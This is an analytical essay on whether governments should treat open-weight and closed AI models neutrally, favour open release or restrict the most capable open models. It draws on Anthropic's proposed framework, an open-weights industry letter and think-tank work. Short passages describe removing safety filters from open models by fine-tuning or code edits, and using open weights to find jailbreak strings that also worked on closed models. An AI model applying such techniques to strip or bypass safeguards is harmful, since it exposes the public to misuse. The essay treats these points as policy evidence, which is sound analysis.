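Stout's 2026 proposal has a milder version of this problem, in the other direction. It would place duties on firms that provide access to models through an API, because they can see accounts, payments and patterns of queries, and so can stop abuse at the lowest cost. The duties would apply to Anthropic and to a cloud company that hosts Moonshot AI's Kimi, but not to someone who runs Kimi on their own machines. This may well be the most efficient place to put the duties, but it burdens hosted use more, and closed developers would have good reason to lobby against it. If the aim is to give firms less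 to fight over, the rules have to be neutral in effect, which is much harder to achieve than neutral wording.

### Punishing harmful uses

Chilson and Whitehair's case for punishing harmful uses starts from the claim that a general-purpose model does harm only when someone uses it. They see three advantages:

- Courts and regulators know more about an actual harm than about everything a model might someday do.
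- Much of the law already exists. A lender that uses AI to discriminate against racial minorities breaks the same law as one that does it by hand.
- A law about uses treats open and closed models alike.

Gulker and colleagues add that job applicants who suspect discrimination can already file complaints, and that this system works without access to a model's code. Thierer likewise wants policy to focus on "bad outputs and bad actors".

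This approach deters people who expect to be caught and punished. It works well against the biased lender, which has an address, assets and a regulator, but much less well against an anonymous criminal abroad. It also helps little if the harm is too large for anyone to compensate. Thierer grants that researchers expect significant difficulty constraining what people do with open models after release. Stout's 2024 comment is otherwise sceptical of regulating for speculative risks, but it calls chemical, biological and nuclear weapons "obvious subjects for regulatory control".

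One of Stout's examples also shows the limits of relying on developers to correct their own mistakes. In early 2024 Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures, such as ethnically diverse US senators from the 1800s. Google quickly switched off the feature, and Stout cites a report that the company's market value had fallen by $96 billion. Google could switch it off because Gemini was a hosted service. A developer that had published the weights would have had the same incentive to fix the problem, but could not have disabled the feature in copies that others had already downloaded.

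The evidence on risk has also changed. In 2024 the Reason Foundation said it saw no specific risks from openness and cited academic work that found too little research to measure them. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, written after Anthropic's Mythos found hundreds of vulnerabilities in Firefox, assumes that open models carry risks, as closed ones do. It asks whether limiting access to one provider controls a capability or only makes it less convenient to obtain. This position is more defensible than the 2024 one, but it depends on how good the alternatives are.

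Bateman and colleagues accept most of the case for neutrality but make an exception for the most dangerous models. They say both forms have legitimate roles and developers may choose between them "within broad parameters". They found no compelling evidence that a major company had released an open model it clearly should have kept closed. But they think some models, mostly future ones, will call for "precautionary friction", meaning gradual release or limited access while evidence comes in. Although this approach bases restrictions on risk, it would still affect open release more, because much of the friction comes before developers publish weights. The paper represents only its signatories' views, and both the models and the evidence have changed since July 2024.

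### A starting point that already leans one way

Critics reply that a government can't be neutral by doing nothing if conditions already favour one side. New America's Open Technology Institute (2024) asked the NTIA for policies to encourage a strong open-source AI ecosystem. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC* summarises the aim as offsetting a trend towards dominant closed systems and the concentration of power in a few companies. The NTIA warned that the market could appear to have more players while a few firms still controlled most of the computing power and skilled staff. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* adds that companies cite uncertainty about risk to justify keeping open models behind closed ones. On this view, uncertainty about the best degree of openness already favours closed release.

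A common statistic for the view that open models need government help comes from the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), which reports that three providers handle about 88% of the AI requests that large US companies send through APIs. The author works for Reflection, an AI company, and uses the figure to argue for investment in open models. Because the figure measures only API traffic, it leaves out companies' use of downloaded weights on their own hardware, which is one of the main reasons to want open weights. American Action Forum puts open models at about a third of usage on OpenRouter in late 2025, and by August 2026 they held most of the top ten places there. OpenRouter's customers aren't typical either, but their use of open models makes it hard to argue that these models can't gain ground without government help.

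The objection that neutrality preserves an existing imbalance is strongest where the government caused the imbalance. American Action Forum says that policymakers have often preferred closed models on the assumption that they are safer, and reports that the Trump administration is considering trade restrictions on Chinese developers of open ones. Removing such burdens is consistent with every sense of neutrality. To correct an advantage that comes from owning more chips, however, the government would have to show that the market has failed and then work out how much help would restore the balance without overshooting, which brings back the knowledge problem. Regulators can also use competition law to address concentrated control over chips directly, without taking a view on whether anyone should publish weights.

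### Ignorance does not point to the middle

Uncertainty about the best degree of openness is no reason to think that it lies near the middle, or near where the market is now. Economic models don't single out the middle. In *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025), an unregulated developer may choose full openness, full closure or something in between, depending on how well its AI model performs and how the developer shares revenue with the firm that adapts the model. These choices suit the developer but may not be best for society. Stout guesses in a 2024 comment that the best solutions will "most likely" combine elements of both forms, but the evidence given there shows only that the answer varies from case to case.

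Supporters of hands-off neutrality can answer that it lets developers choose how open each model is, so a small research model can be fully open and a dangerous one can stay closed. It doesn't assume that a middle degree of openness is best for every model. They can add that intervention has downsides of its own, so a government that has no idea whether more or less openness would be better should not intervene.

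That second reply works only if the possible gains and losses are about equally large. Suppose a government thinks publishing a type of model has a 90% chance of adding 10 units of welfare and a 10% chance of destroying 200. The expected result is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11, so the government has a reason to lean against release. If the possible loss were 50 instead, the result would be +4 and that reason would disappear. The example leaves out the downsides of a restriction and whether it would work, but it shows that someone who defends neutrality on grounds of ignorance needs a view about how bad the worst outcomes could be.

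Neutrality is easy to defend for most models, since years of releases have produced no known disaster. Informed people disagree about the most capable models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* mentions a poll in which AI experts were split over banning future open models that can help create weapons of mass destruction. The NTIA's 2024 review recommended no restrictions but, as quoted in Mozilla's *NTIA Affirms the Importance of Openness in AI*, also found too little evidence to rule them out for the future.

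## The case for favouring open release

Like supporters of neutrality, supporters of open release distrust bans and licences, but they expect a neutral government to leave society with too few open models. They argue that much of the benefit of published weights goes to people who pay the developer nothing, so companies publish less than they should. A few closed providers then gain economic and political power over everyone who relies on AI. They also argue that countries, firms and dissidents need models that no provider can withdraw, and that outside researchers can properly examine a model only if they can download it.

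### The open-weights letter

The best-known statement of this view came out of a dispute over Chinese models. In July 2026, while parts of the Trump administration were weighing restrictions, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which performed nearly as well as the best American models. According to PPC Land, officials had already considered and dropped several ideas, including putting Chinese AI laboratories on a trade blacklist and making American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches.

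On 24 July, 25 companies and groups published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted in his first post on X. Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face signed at once, but the three leading sellers of closed models, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, did not (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). OpenAI and Google added their names within days. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August, with Anthropic still absent.

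According to the signatories, open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own. They say open weights also create competition among developers, and among chip makers, cloud companies and application builders, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They think openness may make AI safer, because more people can find flaws and develop safeguards. The signatories ask the US government to widen access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods, and to avoid "premature restrictions".

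Some supporters of open release concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". A developer loses control of the weights once it publishes them, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. These supporters still oppose prohibition, mainly because defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'.

It is unclear when the signatories would stop considering a restriction premature. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard works for fraud, where regulators can learn from early cases before the total damage becomes large, but it works badly for a harm that could be catastrophic the first time it happens.

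Other signatories besides Nvidia would profit from more open models. The longer list that Microsoft later published includes the chip makers AMD, Intel and Groq, as well as Amazon, CoreWeave and Together AI, which rent out the computers that run downloaded models. A customer who gets the weights free must still pay for hardware, so free models increase demand for what these companies sell. Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation writes in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, November 2026) that Huang also led Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face.

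Closed developers have the opposite interest. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that both companies stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of open weights. It also reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warns of regulatory capture, in which safety rules entrench the largest firms. OpenAI has taken both sides in this dispute, first warning policymakers about powerful open models and then signing the letter.

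Some supporters of open release do not sell chips or hosting. The ACLU of Oklahoma, a civil liberties group, argues that openness in AI is good for democracy. Thirty economists and associated experts, including Claudia Goldin, David Autor and Susan Athey, signed Mozilla's *Statement from Economists on the Importance of Open Source AI*, which urges governments and companies to "proactively promote, rather than restrict" open-source AI. They expect open-source AI to help new firms enter the market and to let non-profits try uses that would not justify the price of a closed model.

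The economists separate two meanings of safety. They argue that openness generally helps people who want to make an AI product safe, but that whether it creates new dangers from malicious users is a matter of "vigorous debate". They would let national security agencies reduce those dangers in the way that least affects open development. Yet they conclude that the benefits will come at "very low cost", which is the point under debate. They cite encryption as a precedent, where the feared harms never approached the economic gains. That precedent gives only limited reassurance, because encryption mostly protects its user, whereas a capable model can also help its user attack someone else.

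### Benefits that developers cannot charge for

Open models account for roughly a third of AI use but only 4% of the revenue, according to Mozilla. Supporters of open release see this gap as value that developers create and others receive. Jamison and Yu likewise find in *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* that openness brings developers limited income in the short run. If so, a company that considers only its own profits may keep a model closed even when society would be better off if it were open.

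The August commentary from Brookings gives examples of what users gain from open models. A car or rescue drone that sends its data to a distant server may wait tens of milliseconds for an answer, which can be too long, and the car or drone stops working properly if the connection fails. An open model can run on the vehicle itself. The commentary also argues that open weights will lead to more harnesses, the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions for a particular job. That advantage is probably smaller than it sounds, because outsiders also build harnesses for closed models through APIs.

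The revenue gap alone does not show that developers publish too little. Open models earn little partly because they are cheap, and some companies publish them to help sell other products or services. Neutralists reply that these companies may already have enough reason to publish.

### Power over the people who use AI

If most workers and public agencies come to need AI, the few companies that supply it will be able to set the terms. A guest author in AI Frontiers calls this "digital feudalism". The Brookings commentary also warns that these companies would be rich and important enough to shape their own regulation and keep competitors out.

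Published weights reduce this power because the provider of a hosted model can raise its price, change its behaviour or turn a customer away, and none of this affects someone with a downloaded copy. Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* stresses that such users can keep using one version that they have tested. But the copy becomes outdated, and openness protects users less reliably from the developer of the next model. If only a few companies can afford to train that model, users depend on those companies again. The AI Frontiers author admits that perhaps only firms with another lucrative business can give frontier models away, and perhaps only for a time.

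Krikorian (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, argues in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that as models become cheap and interchangeable, power shifts to the harness, the software that determines what an AI system can access and remember. He compares people who use a harness to farmers who bought tractors whose software the manufacturer still controls. He advises users to store accumulated data in portable formats and keep a second model ready. If he is right, people could be locked in even if a government made sure that every model had open weights. Competition authorities could require portability for open and closed models alike, which neutralists can accept.

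Supporters of restriction also worry about power, but mostly about someone else holding it. On 27 July, Anthropic published a reply to the letter in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that his main fear is an authoritarian government with better AI than the United States. He thinks whether the models have open weights is irrelevant to that danger, and he would address it by keeping advanced chips from such governments.

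### Models that nobody can switch off

The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave supporters of open release their most concrete example. The R Street Institute describes the US order that led to it as proof that Washington had found a kill switch. The order covered only foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but the company disabled both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The Next Web reported that checking nationality across a shared cloud service was impractical. Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details of its security concern, and that the flaw in question appeared to be minor. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the R Street Institute puts the outage at 18 days.

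Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, quotes Henna Virkkunen, the EU official in charge of technological sovereignty, calling the cutoff "another wake-up call". Kerry was acting US commerce secretary when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance led foreign customers to look for alternatives, and he expects similar damage now. He counts 46 countries putting public money into some 135 projects to build their own AI. Surman (2026), in *Mozilla President*, wants such "middle powers" to form a coalition around open-source AI, and notes that Canada's national strategy already prioritises it.

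Open weights solve only part of the problem. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) warns that access alone does not give a country the knowledge to steer a model or the ability to replace what it depends on. It recommends an exit plan for any open model that a government adopts without helping to develop it. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and the R Street Institute reports that Beijing may limit foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, other countries would keep the copies they had but might not get newer versions.

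A country also doesn't need the best model to cope with losing access to hosted ones. A hospital that loses its hosted service can carry on with a good open model from last year. The sovereignty argument therefore strongly supports having capable open models available, but it is a weaker reason to publish the most capable ones.

Gladstein argues that open release helps individuals. He describes a dissident planning a protest overnight, who cannot safely type her plans into ChatGPT or Claude because the company can read them and a government can demand them. She may not even be able to subscribe, since closed services usually require a card from a bank that the company trusts. With a local model, she needs nobody's permission and her plans stay on her laptop. The Human Rights Foundation has trained dozens of activists to use AI assistants, and these activists have built projects such as online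 museums for political prisoners and apps for the families of jailed dissidents.

He admits that models small enough for a phone are still too weak to run the assistants that activists need. This weakens the argument as a case against narrow restrictions, because supporters of restriction would leave alone most of the models that a dissident can run at home. Amodei, for example, calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Restrictions will conflict more with activists' needs if stronger models can run on ordinary laptops.

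### What outsiders can examine

Outside researchers need the weights for some interpretability work, so they depend on what developers publish. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". The Open Source Initiative argues on security grounds that a US restriction would not make Chinese models disappear, but could stop American researchers from examining models that the rest of the world continued to use.

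This is a good argument against a broad ban, though a government could answer it by exempting research. Closed developers could also let vetted researchers work with their weights under supervision. Supporters of open release would object that the company would then choose who examines its models, and that researchers who depend on its goodwill may hesitate to publish unfavourable findings.

An open model is probably more susceptible to misuse than its closed equivalent, other things being equal, because users can easily remove a downloaded model's safeguards. The AI Frontiers article accepts this while still arguing for openness at the frontier. The Open Source Initiative, which also favours openness, goes too far when it cites research that found no evidence that open models are more vulnerable to misuse.

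### Who should have to prove what

The August 2025 AI Frontiers commentary makes the most careful argument for openness by default. When nobody knows how dangerous a new model is, cautious lawmakers turn to licences, export controls or liability for what others do with it. A closed developer can comply with such rules, but an open one may be unable to, as with the monitoring rule discussed earlier. Exemptions for small models help only for a while, because a developer whose models improve eventually crosses the threshold and faces all the duties at once. Cautious laws can therefore push developers towards closed release even if they never mention openness.

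One proposal is that governments should permit powerful open models unless a model poses an unacceptable risk that no cheaper measure can reduce. Many of the cheaper measures lie outside the model. Banks can block suspicious payments, software companies can fix vulnerabilities, and suppliers of synthetic DNA can screen their customers. The proposal would also require a minimum level of confidence in the estimates of harm before any restriction, so that governments don't act on speculative projections.

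This last condition is the hardest to defend. Suppose a disaster would reduce welfare by 1,000 units. One official has good data showing that a release has a 2% chance of causing it. Another has almost no data and thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0% or 4%. The first expects a loss of 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, and the second expects ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.04 × 1,000 = 20. The second official has more to gain from further testing, but their lack of confidence doesn't reduce the expected loss.

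A better defence of the condition is that officials tend to exaggerate vague dangers, because voters blame them for a disaster but not for an invention that never appeared. Demanding good evidence would correct for this. But developers can be biased the other way, because they gain from a release and other people bear much of the harm.

The evidence has also changed since the commentary appeared. Its author wrote that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. Mythos's discoveries in Firefox suggest that this is no longer true, at least for hacking. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites an estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. This is the kind of specific evidence the author asked for, though it does not prove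 that publishing such a model does more harm than good.

### Three different demands

Supporters of open release ask governments for no special restrictions on open models, exemption from duties that apply to everyone else, and public money. They often do not distinguish between these requests.

The demand that open release face no special restriction is compatible with neutrality. So is openness by default, if it means only that governments permit open release, since they also permit closed release by default. The R Street Institute and others who favour neutrality agree with the demand. Even Amodei says that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open weights. He argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because the people to worry about are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses.

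Amodei instead wants mandatory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The AI Frontiers article would also accept independent tests if necessary. The two seem to differ over what should happen when a model does badly. The article proposes that the developer share the findings and document a "considered release decision", whereas Anthropic's June statement said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent legal process. This power would probably stop open releases more often than closed ones, because after a bad result a closed developer can add filters or limit who has access, while an open developer has to change the model itself. Supporters of open release can therefore call it a special restriction on open models in neutral wording, and supporters of restriction can answer that open and closed releases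 differ in risk.

The second demand is for exemptions, which depart from formal neutrality. In 2023, open-source groups asked EU lawmakers to make clear that posting AI components on a public site is not commercial activity (Tech Brew, 2023). The AI Alliance, a group that campaigns for open AI, says that New York's RAISE Act would be unworkable for the open developers it covers. In California, GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs asked for changes to the state's AI Transparency Act because its provisions on revoking licences conflict with open-source licences, which are permanent by design.

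Neutralists object that an exemption rewards a company for choosing one form of release, and that lawmakers should instead amend any duty that only hosted services can meet. The California request comes close to this, since the coalition wants targeted amendments, not immunity from the law. Supporters of restriction make a stronger objection, that if a duty exists to stop serious misuse and open developers cannot carry it out, exempting them removes the protection where it may matter most. This objection is strong when the duty is to cut off dangerous users, but much weaker when it concerns licence terms, which a criminal with a downloaded copy will ignore.

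The demand for public money departs from hands-off neutrality. If only open developers can get the money, it also departs from neutrality of effect. The requests in the July letter favour open developers only mildly, because closed developers could also use shared datasets and evaluation tools, and a start-up with subsidised computing power could keep its model closed. Surman, however, praises the EU for planning procurement guidelines that favour open source.

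Hedlin goes much further and proposes an advance market commitment, in which the US government promises to pay for open models that meet set standards of performance and safety. The government would spend tens of billions of dollars, pay only on delivery, and take no shares in the companies. Agencies that benefit from running their own models would also prefer secure American open ones. Hedlin believes this would help American open developers raise capital, and that the United States could negotiate safety standards with China more credibly if it had its own frontier open models that the standards would cover.

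A neutralist will doubt that officials can write the right standards in advance for a technology that changes within months, and will expect companies to lobby over every clause. Paying on delivery protects taxpayers if the developer fails, but not if officials choose the wrong target. Another company could also buy the developer, and *Europe and Open Source AI* recommends safeguards to keep publicly funded assets serving the public even then.

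Supporters of restriction worry that the government would be paying to give everyone stronger capabilities. Hedlin accepts that open weights pose special safety problems, but argues that Chinese models will spread regardless, so the United States should develop and share methods for removing dangerous capabilities and making safeguards harder to strip out. This argument supports funding the safety methods first. Paying for the models themselves makes sense only if the standards include a demanding test of whether the safeguards survive tampering, and if the government is prepared to pay nothing when no model passes.

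## The case for restricting open release of the most capable models

Supporters of restriction object to only a small number of open releases. They think most current models can stay open, and some want governments to buy more open models. But they argue that if a model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, publishing its weights would put everyone at risk permanently, and no single company should be free to make that choice.

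### The argument of 2023

In July 2023 Amodei told the US Congress that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path", as Krikorian recalls. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues set out the argument in detail later that year in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). Most of them worked at universities or research institutes such as the Centre for the Governance of AI. They accepted that open source had so far brought "substantial net benefits" and did not claim that any existing model was too dangerous to publish, but they expected that some models in the near future would be, "at least initially". They were concerned with models that can do a broad range of intellectual tasks, often as well as people or better. That description fits the leading models of 2026 much better than those of 2023.

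Much of the case for restriction is about the control that a developer gives up by releasing a model openly. Anyone could switch off the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, by deleting one line of code. Fine-tuning a model to teach it something dangerous is harder, because it takes a suitable dataset, computing power and skill, but it still costs far less than training a model from scratch. Seger and colleagues put the cost of training the largest Llama 2 model at $1.7–3.4 million, and the cost of getting an answer from it at no more than a few cents. Some attackers would need only a few answers, for example to find one serious flaw in a power station's software.

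Published weights can also weaken the safeguards of closed models. In one experiment that Seger and colleagues describe, researchers used the weights of two open models to search automatically for strings of characters that make a model obey harmful requests. The strings also worked against GPT-4, Bard and Claude, whose weights were not public.

Users may also have a reason to refuse a corrected version of an AI model, because a safety update often takes away something they could do before. People usually want security updates for ordinary software because those updates protect them. Seger and colleagues also doubt that publishing models will make them safer in the way that publishing source code often does. Programmers can usually fix a software bug completely and send the patch out automatically, but model developers may not be able to find the cause of bad behaviour, and their fixes are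 often partial. The paper's conclusion that openness will tend to favour attackers is tentative, because the balance differs between models and uses.

The people who bear these risks have no say in the release, and the least cautious developer can decide for everyone. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025. Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure what Anthropic's risk tests measure, so the comparison doesn't show that R1 was equally dangerous, but DeepSeek didn't have to convince anyone outside the company that it wasn't.

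This problem gets worse as the number of developers grows. Suppose ten developers have similar models that are too dangerous to publish, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that its own is safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Real developers probably make some of the same mistakes, which would lower the figure, but it would still be above 5% unless their mistakes always coincided.

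### What Anthropic asks for

Anthropic at first supported only transparency laws. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have missed the worst of them. Anthropic had this problem with its own voluntary safety policies. Most of the compliance work went into fixed requirements that turned out to matter little, while the policies did not cover some of the biggest risks.

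Amodei thinks the hacking abilities of Mythos have since removed the doubt about whether the risks are real. He compares the most capable models to aircraft, which have to pass technical tests and audits, and wants releases "blocked or reversed" if a model falls short. He thinks stricter measures may become necessary if models come to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

The details are in the *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) released with the essay. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Their main duties would be to:

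- test their models for help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, loss of human control, and automated research that could worsen the other dangers
- publish the results, along with a general risk report at least every six months
- have an independent evaluator examine the models and review the risk report
- protect the weights from theft

The framework leaves open how a government should stop unsafe models. An agency could fine a developer, forbid it to deploy further models until it corrects a violation or, in extreme cases, order it to restrict a model already in use. Anthropic suggests that, to prevent abuse of this power, the agency might have to go to court and could act only on a fixed list of violations. The list includes a finding that the developer's models pose a significant risk of catastrophe "even taking active safeguards into account".

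The framework would hold models "of equivalent capabilities to the same standards" and does not mention open weights, but several of its provisions rely on the developer still controlling the model. A duty to protect weights from theft serves little purpose once anyone may download them. An order to restrict a model already in use would shut down a hosted service but leave downloaded copies running. The evaluator's review of a six-monthly report could come long after people had copied a dangerous model. For open releases, the framework can work only if the tests and any veto come before publication.

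In Anthropic's statement of 27 July 2026, Amodei asked for mandatory tests before release, though he rejected blanket bans on open-weight models. The trade blacklist that US officials had considered for Chinese laboratories would have come close to such a ban. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), it would in effect have stopped American companies from using those laboratories' models without a licence. Amodei also asked for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and for action against industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, from the tests.

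In the statement, Amodei is more cautious about open weights than he was in 2023. He writes that they may be riskier than closed models, but that tests should establish whether they are and whether developers can reduce the risk. He also mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in separate modules, which might make open weights safer. He disagrees with the open-weights letter mostly over its confidence that openness helps defenders. He fears that someone with a capable enough model might quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while defending a population would take years even in the best case.

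Amodei wants tests for every sufficiently capable model, but the framework exempts developers below its size thresholds, however dangerous their models are. Open release makes this gap more serious, because a small company's weights can spread as widely as a large company's. Anthropic says a capability threshold may make sense as training becomes cheaper.

### Openness in proportion to demonstrated safety

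Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, propose that the more dangerous a model could be, the more evidence of safety its developer would need before publishing its weights. Government AI safety institutes would lead work on the thresholds and test methods. Developers could then present what the UK's institute calls a safety case, a structured argument that links specific claims about a system's safety to evidence.

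Özcan and colleagues think that open access may remain right for most models. If a frontier model exceeded the safety threshold but was valuable for science, vetted researchers could download it under security conditions, much as they now apply for medical data from UK Biobank. Others could use it in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. Some future models might not be safe under any of these arrangements, and Özcan and colleagues write that such a model "must not be released at all". Taken literally, that would rule out a hosted service too.

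The thresholds would be hard to agree on. Özcan and colleagues compare a US National Academies study of AI and biological weapons with one by the RAND Corporation. Both organizations concluded that making such a weapon still took substantial expertise, but they looked at different kinds of AI system, and RAND treated the danger as much more urgent.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, argue that the lack of shared standards makes each new open model "another uncontrolled experiment on the public". OpenAI delayed its open models in 2025 for more safety tests. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks of OpenAI's release, without presenting comparable evaluations. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel also argue that caution protects openness, because one serious misuse could turn the public against all open models.

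The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* makes the same argument using the example of nuclear power, where accidents shaped public acceptance and regulation for decades. The centre's policy isn't neutral, since it would restrict access to frontier models and support other open models. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, and the centre wants some of this money to go to European open-weight developers. Open projects could also get preferential access to the EU's publicly funded computing centres. The centre opposes a general duty to buy open models, because closed ones will probably remain better for many tasks.

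### Four kinds of restriction

Critics often treat these proposals as a ban, but they combine several kinds of restriction:

- **A ban above a capability level** forbids the release of any model that crosses a line, whatever its developer can show. None of these proposals goes quite that far, because they all let evidence of safety change the answer.
- **A licence** makes release depend on official permission. Seger and colleagues list licensing among the options for enforcement. Amodei's comparison with aircraft points the same way, although Anthropic's framework would let an agency intervene and would not require it to approve every release.
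- **A delay** postpones publication until society has better defences or developers have better safeguards. This is what "at least initially" means in the 2023 paper. A company that waits alone may lose customers to its rivals, so the paper notes that delays are less costly to a developer if regulation imposes them on the whole industry.
- **A duty to show safety before release** puts the burden of proof on the developer. It is the main idea in *Beyond the Binary*.

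Each can be compatible with risk-based neutrality or can single out open weights, depending on how a government drafts it.

| Restriction | Compatible with risk-based neutrality if | Singles out open weights if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban above a capability level | It also covers hosted access | It forbids only the publication of weights |
| Licence | Every model above the threshold needs one | Only open release needs one |
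| Delay | All public access waits for the same tests | Hosted access starts at once and only the weights wait |
| Duty to show safety | Both forms must meet the same limit on risk | Only developers who publish weights must prove anything |

In practice, delays nearly always apply only to open weights, because the usual plan is to offer hosted access first and learn from it. Anthropic's proposed tests are compatible with risk-based neutrality. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers that apply mainly to open release, but they also worry that in the EU, closed models might face rigorous scrutiny while equally capable open ones get little.

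Seger and colleagues also consider making developers liable for harm they could have foreseen. Liability is more flexible than a licence and usually less burdensome. But it cannot stop a release in advance, and it may be hard to prove that a published model caused a particular crime. They therefore see liability as a complement to regulation.

### Why supporters of restriction reject equal treatment

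Supporters of restriction think a government is still making a choice when it applies the same rule to releases with different risks. Suppose 1,000 people try to use a model to plan an attack, and filters and account checks stop 950 of them when the developer hosts it. If the developer publishes the weights instead, nothing stops them, and for simplicity we can assume all 1,000 are able to run the model. A rule based only on the model's capability would treat the two releases alike, even though publication helps twenty times as many people plan an attack. A rule that limited the number of people who get such help could allow the hosted version and forbid publication.

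Anthropic's framework assesses the risk that remains with active safeguards in place. Seger and colleagues recommended in 2023 that testers have fine-tuning access before a model's release, so that they can see how others might alter it once it is published. A government cannot choose between these two approaches by declaring itself neutral.

This is a good argument against the claim that identical treatment is automatically fair. It doesn't show that any particular model should stay closed, because that depends on how many of the 1,000 could get the same help elsewhere and how much harm they could do with it.

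### Theft and misuse of closed models

The open-weights letter, quoted by Willison, replies that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail". One of the best examples comes from Seger and colleagues. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, and about a week later someone leaked them to the public. Supporters of restriction answer that theft is a reason to guard weights better, which is why Anthropic's framework includes a duty to do so. But the leak is a serious problem for proposals to let vetted researchers download a dangerous model, because a single careless or dishonest recipient could make it public. Giving researchers access through a sandbox looks safer, though it would limit their research somewhat.

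Keeping a model closed is meant to force anyone who wants to misuse it to become a customer or steal it. Krikorian misses this when he argues that a developer can cut off only its own customers, and that the people Amodei fears were never customers. His argument is also partly wrong, since the operation that collected millions of exchanges with Claude used fraudulent customer accounts. But he is right that cutting off an account does nothing about people who run another company's open model.

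### The interests of closed developers

People have suspected that safety arguments serve large companies for as long as restrictions have been proposed. CSET quotes the prominent AI researcher Andrew Ng as saying that lobbyists for companies that would rather not compete with open source were exaggerating the danger to get licensing laws. Seger and colleagues conceded in 2023 that companies might use safety as an excuse to gain an advantage. When Amodei published his essay in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance.

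Anthropic has an unusually direct interest in restricting open release. The White House has accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, which now competes with Fable. The Next Web calls Anthropic's position coherent but "extremely convenient", and adds that the convenience doesn't make the safety case wrong. Krikorian notes that the loudest safety arguments came around the time models became cheap enough to threaten closed developers' business.

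Some evidence also counts against the purely commercial explanation. Anthropic's tests would apply to its own models, and Amodei rejects the ban that would most simply protect the company. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that the company's idiosyncrasies have strained its relations with developers, policymakers and partners. Researchers who don't sell AI models, including Seger and colleagues and staff at the Centre for Future Generations, make much the same argument about dangerous weights.

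The rules could help incumbents even if Amodei's motives are good. Chip controls and action against distillation would slow the Chinese companies that compete with Anthropic on price. In *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya finds his concerns about cybersecurity credible but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers. The firm would base regulation on capability, risk and enforceable controls, not openness alone.

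One way to tell a safety rule from a protectionist one is to ask whether an open developer can pass it. If a company leaves hazardous material out of its training data, and testers try to restore the dangerous capability and fail, a safety rule should let the company publish the model, even though that would leave Anthropic with a strong open competitor. It also matters who writes and runs the tests. Anthropic suggests randomly assigning highly rated evaluators to developers, which would make it harder for a company to choose a lenient one. Large companies could still lobby over what the tests contain.

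### Releases from abroad

A restriction in one country does not bind developers in others. Krikorian points out that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Mistral are mostly beyond Washington's reach, and that about two million open models are already on Hugging Face. An American rule would also change little at first, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already keep their strongest models closed. It would matter more if one of them, or a new American developer, were to openly release a model well ahead of the foreign ones.

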